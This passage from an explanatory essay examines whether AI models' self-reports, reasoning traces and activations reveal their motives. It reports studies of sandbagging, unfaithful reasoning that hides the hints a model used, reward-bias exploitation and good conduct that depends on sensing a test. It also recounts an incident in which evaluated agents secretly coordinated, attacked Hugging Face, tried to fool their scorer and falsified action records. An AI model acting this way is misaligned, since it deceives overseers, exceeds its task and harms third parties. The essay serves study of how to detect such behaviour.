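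The model's statements therefore listed effects but not the goal they served. An investigator who saw the 16 odd habits and learned that a reward model happens to favour all of them would still have a good clue to the objective. It is also unclear whether these statements count as the model's own account, since the adapter changes the network before it answers. They are more like readings from an instrument that makes mistakes. When Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that secretly underperformed on tests, 33% of the responses mentioned some such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't underperform. One such response has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a 50% probability that a model is secretly underperforming to 68%.

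### Whether a model describes itself or AI in general

Researchers had deliberately given most of these models strong, unusual tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked instead whether models can predict their ordinary behaviour. They used nine existing tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and discriminating between people. They tested 12 models, counting three leading ones twice because they ran these both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model showed the tested behaviour in a range of situations, and correlated these rates with the model's own predictions.

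Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to predict their own behaviour in a set of tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Llama 3.3 70B was asked how often it would do this in various academic subjects, and it predicted 0% every time. Across all the models and tests, the predictions models made from a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions.

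As a control, Blandfort and Pawar showed each model the same test questions but asked how often "capable AI agents in general" would do these things. Those answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.35. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly found that outsiders' guesses matched students' explanations of their own judgments. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a theory of how AI assistants behave.

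Asking models about themselves instead of a typical AI agent made one difference, lowering the rates they gave for harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. If the trustees want to know how often their assistant would hide bad news, asking how often assistants in general would do so may get them a less flattering answer that is no less accurate.

An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Models trained to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour did better than other models trained on the same data. The two results are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training on a model's own record can improve narrow predictions, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

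Models' answers to personality questionnaires are a similarly poor guide to their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that all 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential. For the nine models whose self-descriptions could be compared with ratings by people, the two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that, for several traits, the higher a model rated itself, the lower its behaviour generally scored.

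### Reasoning traces

Many models now write text, called a reasoning trace, while working toward an answer or action. A trace might be a better guide to a model's motives than its answer to a later question, because the model writes the trace before acting and may use it to decide what to do. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, tested whether traces mention what influenced the model's answer.

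*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice exam questions and added a hint toward one option. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information the model wasn't supposed to have. If a model changed its answer to fit the hint, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged this in its trace. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, a model can answer the same question with and without the hint.

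When a hint in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation wasn't a sign of a faithful one. In another part of the study, models that were rewarded during training for exploiting hints came to use them more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

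On these figures, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose there is an even chance that a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, and that its trace would never mention a hint that had no effect. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the probability that the hint changed the answer falls only from 50% to 43%.

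Other models acknowledged hints more often when Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions. Their rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. If there was initially a 50% chance that the DeepSeek model had used a hint, a reasoning trace that didn't mention the hint would lower that chance to about 9%. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

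These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints from a user's opinion, the classifiers sometimes agreed little more than they would by chance. A keyword search by Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a trace can mention a hint without admitting that it was decisive. The safer conclusion is that the trustees should read the trace as well as the answer.

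A model's reasoning trace may also leave out influences because they don't seem worth mentioning. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and under 2% of helpful ones. People may likewise be less likely to mention a friend who helped them get a maths problem right than one who misled them.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers, and supports it with a different line of reasoning each time. At least one of those lines of reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

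A model's reasoning trace can be unfaithful without any intention to mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that a model may settle on an answer and then rationalise it, or use the text as scaffolding for a calculation that the words don't describe. It may also encode its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. No leading developer reports comprehensive tests of faithfulness, and those that report some tests use different ones, so it is hard to tell whether newer models are improving. According to The Stack, the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its traces can be monitored. However, OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told them to try.

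### What models notice about their own states

A language model processes text by passing lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Researchers can measure and change these numbers, which gives them another way to check what the model says about itself.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on similar text in ordinary type. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. In a control run with no injection, it reported noticing nothing. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer.

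Lindsey calls a model's report of its internal state introspective only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. The report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also register the state in some way, since an injection that merely pushed a model to say "love" could make it answer "I am thinking about love" even if it had noticed nothing. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. He also warns that the models may have made up other details of their replies, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

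In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. In Hall and Johansson's experiments, people likewise defended choices they hadn't made. Lindsey's result is more encouraging in one way, because the model's claim about its intention depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. It also shows that tampering with that state can make the model wrong about its intention.

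### Why a representation is not yet a motive

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. Applied to one moment in the model's processing, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce if the occasion arises.

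For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared high on the list before the model gave it as its answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby, which shows that the pattern helped cause the report.

The researchers also divided the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens picks out and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. If a motive lay in the larger part, asking the model about it might reveal very little.

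It would be a mistake to treat the words on these lists as a model's motives. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared on the list. Even telling the model to ignore a subject made that subject appear more often than giving no instruction. If "honest" appears while the charity's assistant writes its report, it may be only because somebody has mentioned honesty.

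A property can also guide a model without appearing on the list. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose next word had to fit the past tense. The model continued them correctly, but "past" appeared on the list only when they asked it when the events took place. So a model could be pursuing reward or reputation even if neither word appeared on the list.

A representation should at least affect what the model does if it is to count as evidence of a motive. One of the paper's experiments comes close to showing this. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, without directly training it to behave better. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared on the list. When the researchers removed these concepts from the model's activations, most of the improvement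 disappeared. The experiment uses Kant's method, with the advantage that the researchers could remove specific concepts and leave the rest of the model alone.

The experiment also suggests that training what a model would say can sometimes change what it does. Xu and colleagues had found only weak and unpredictable effects when they trained small models to reverse their stated views. The two studies used different models, methods and situations, so it isn't clear which difference explains their different results.

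A concept can affect a model's behaviour without revealing the motive behind it. A model could use "honest" to work out how to tell the truth or how to please whoever is grading it. In other tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was apparently recognising that it was in an evaluation. Removing these concepts sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that hadn't appeared before, so the model's good conduct had depended partly on treating the situation as a test. To distinguish a motive to tell the truth from a motive to please, researchers would have to see whether the model still told the truth when it had no sign that anyone would approve.

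The lens did produce a useful clue about a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, surfacing the words "reward" and "bias". When Shenoy and colleagues questioned a replica of such a model, it never stated its objective. The words helped because the researchers already knew the objective. Without that knowledge, the words would have justified further investigation but not a conclusion about what the objective was.

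### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning traces. They judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

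An AI system read the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason that appeared. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 traces and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, so at least 86 agents showed both. It also found a wish to help other agents in 21. These counts barely distinguish the two leading motives, but when the system had to pick each agent's main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

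The agents' actions fit this ranking. They had already worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, so an agent that wanted only an answer had little reason to continue. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers they had got improperly. Many also thought their tasks could not be completed as intended. They had spent days trying to learn about the scorer or fool it before they turned to Hugging Face, and their activity there dropped partly because they found nothing relevant to that aim.

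The traces showed that the agents had acted on a false belief, which would have been very hard to infer from their actions. As far as the investigators could tell, no scorer was going to read those records, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who didn't know about the false belief might have concluded that the agents wanted something else entirely.

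There is also some reason to think that the agents weren't writing their traces for an audience. They worked hard to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, which was often incriminating. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But in another case, an agent objected that emailing a stranger to ask for access would be manipulative, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea.

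Wijk and colleagues wrote that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they hadn't had time to check the tags closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. I think the attribution is probably right about the group, mainly because the agents' conduct independently supports it, but it is much less secure for any particular agent.

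### When an account adds information

Suppose the trustees ask their assistant why it left out the spoiled grain, and it replies that it values honesty and must have overlooked the figure. An assistant trained to be polite and apologetic would probably say this whatever the cause, so the reply is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose instead it replies that the figure was on a sheet labelled "internal", which it took to mean that supporters shouldn't see it. Training alone would be unlikely to produce such a specific reply, so it is better evidence.

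Invented numbers can show how large the difference might be. Suppose the trustees start with a 10% probability that the label caused the omission. If the assistant would mention the label 30% of the time when it was the cause and 3% of the time when it wasn't, a mention has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability to about 53%. If it would give the apology 90% of the time when the label was the cause and 85% of the time when it wasn't, the apology raises the probability only to about 10.5%.

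The trustees can then check the explanation by asking for the report twenty times without the label and twenty times with it, keeping everything else the same. If the grain appears in 18 of the reports without the label and two of those with it, the label made a difference. They could also show another model the spreadsheet and the unsatisfactory report, and ask why an assistant might have written it. If that model suggests the label just as readily, their own assistant may only have made a good guess from the same evidence. The guess would still be useful, because it gave the trustees something to test.

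Even when an explanation like this correctly identifies what prompted the omission, it leaves some doubt about the motive. The assistant may have wanted to respect the charity's confidentiality, or it may have wanted to make the charity look good and used confidentiality as an excuse. To test this, the trustees could tell it that supporters may see everything on the sheet, then ask for the report again. If it now includes the grain, confidentiality is more likely to have been the motive. If it finds a new reason to leave the grain out, the trustees should give its reasons less weight.
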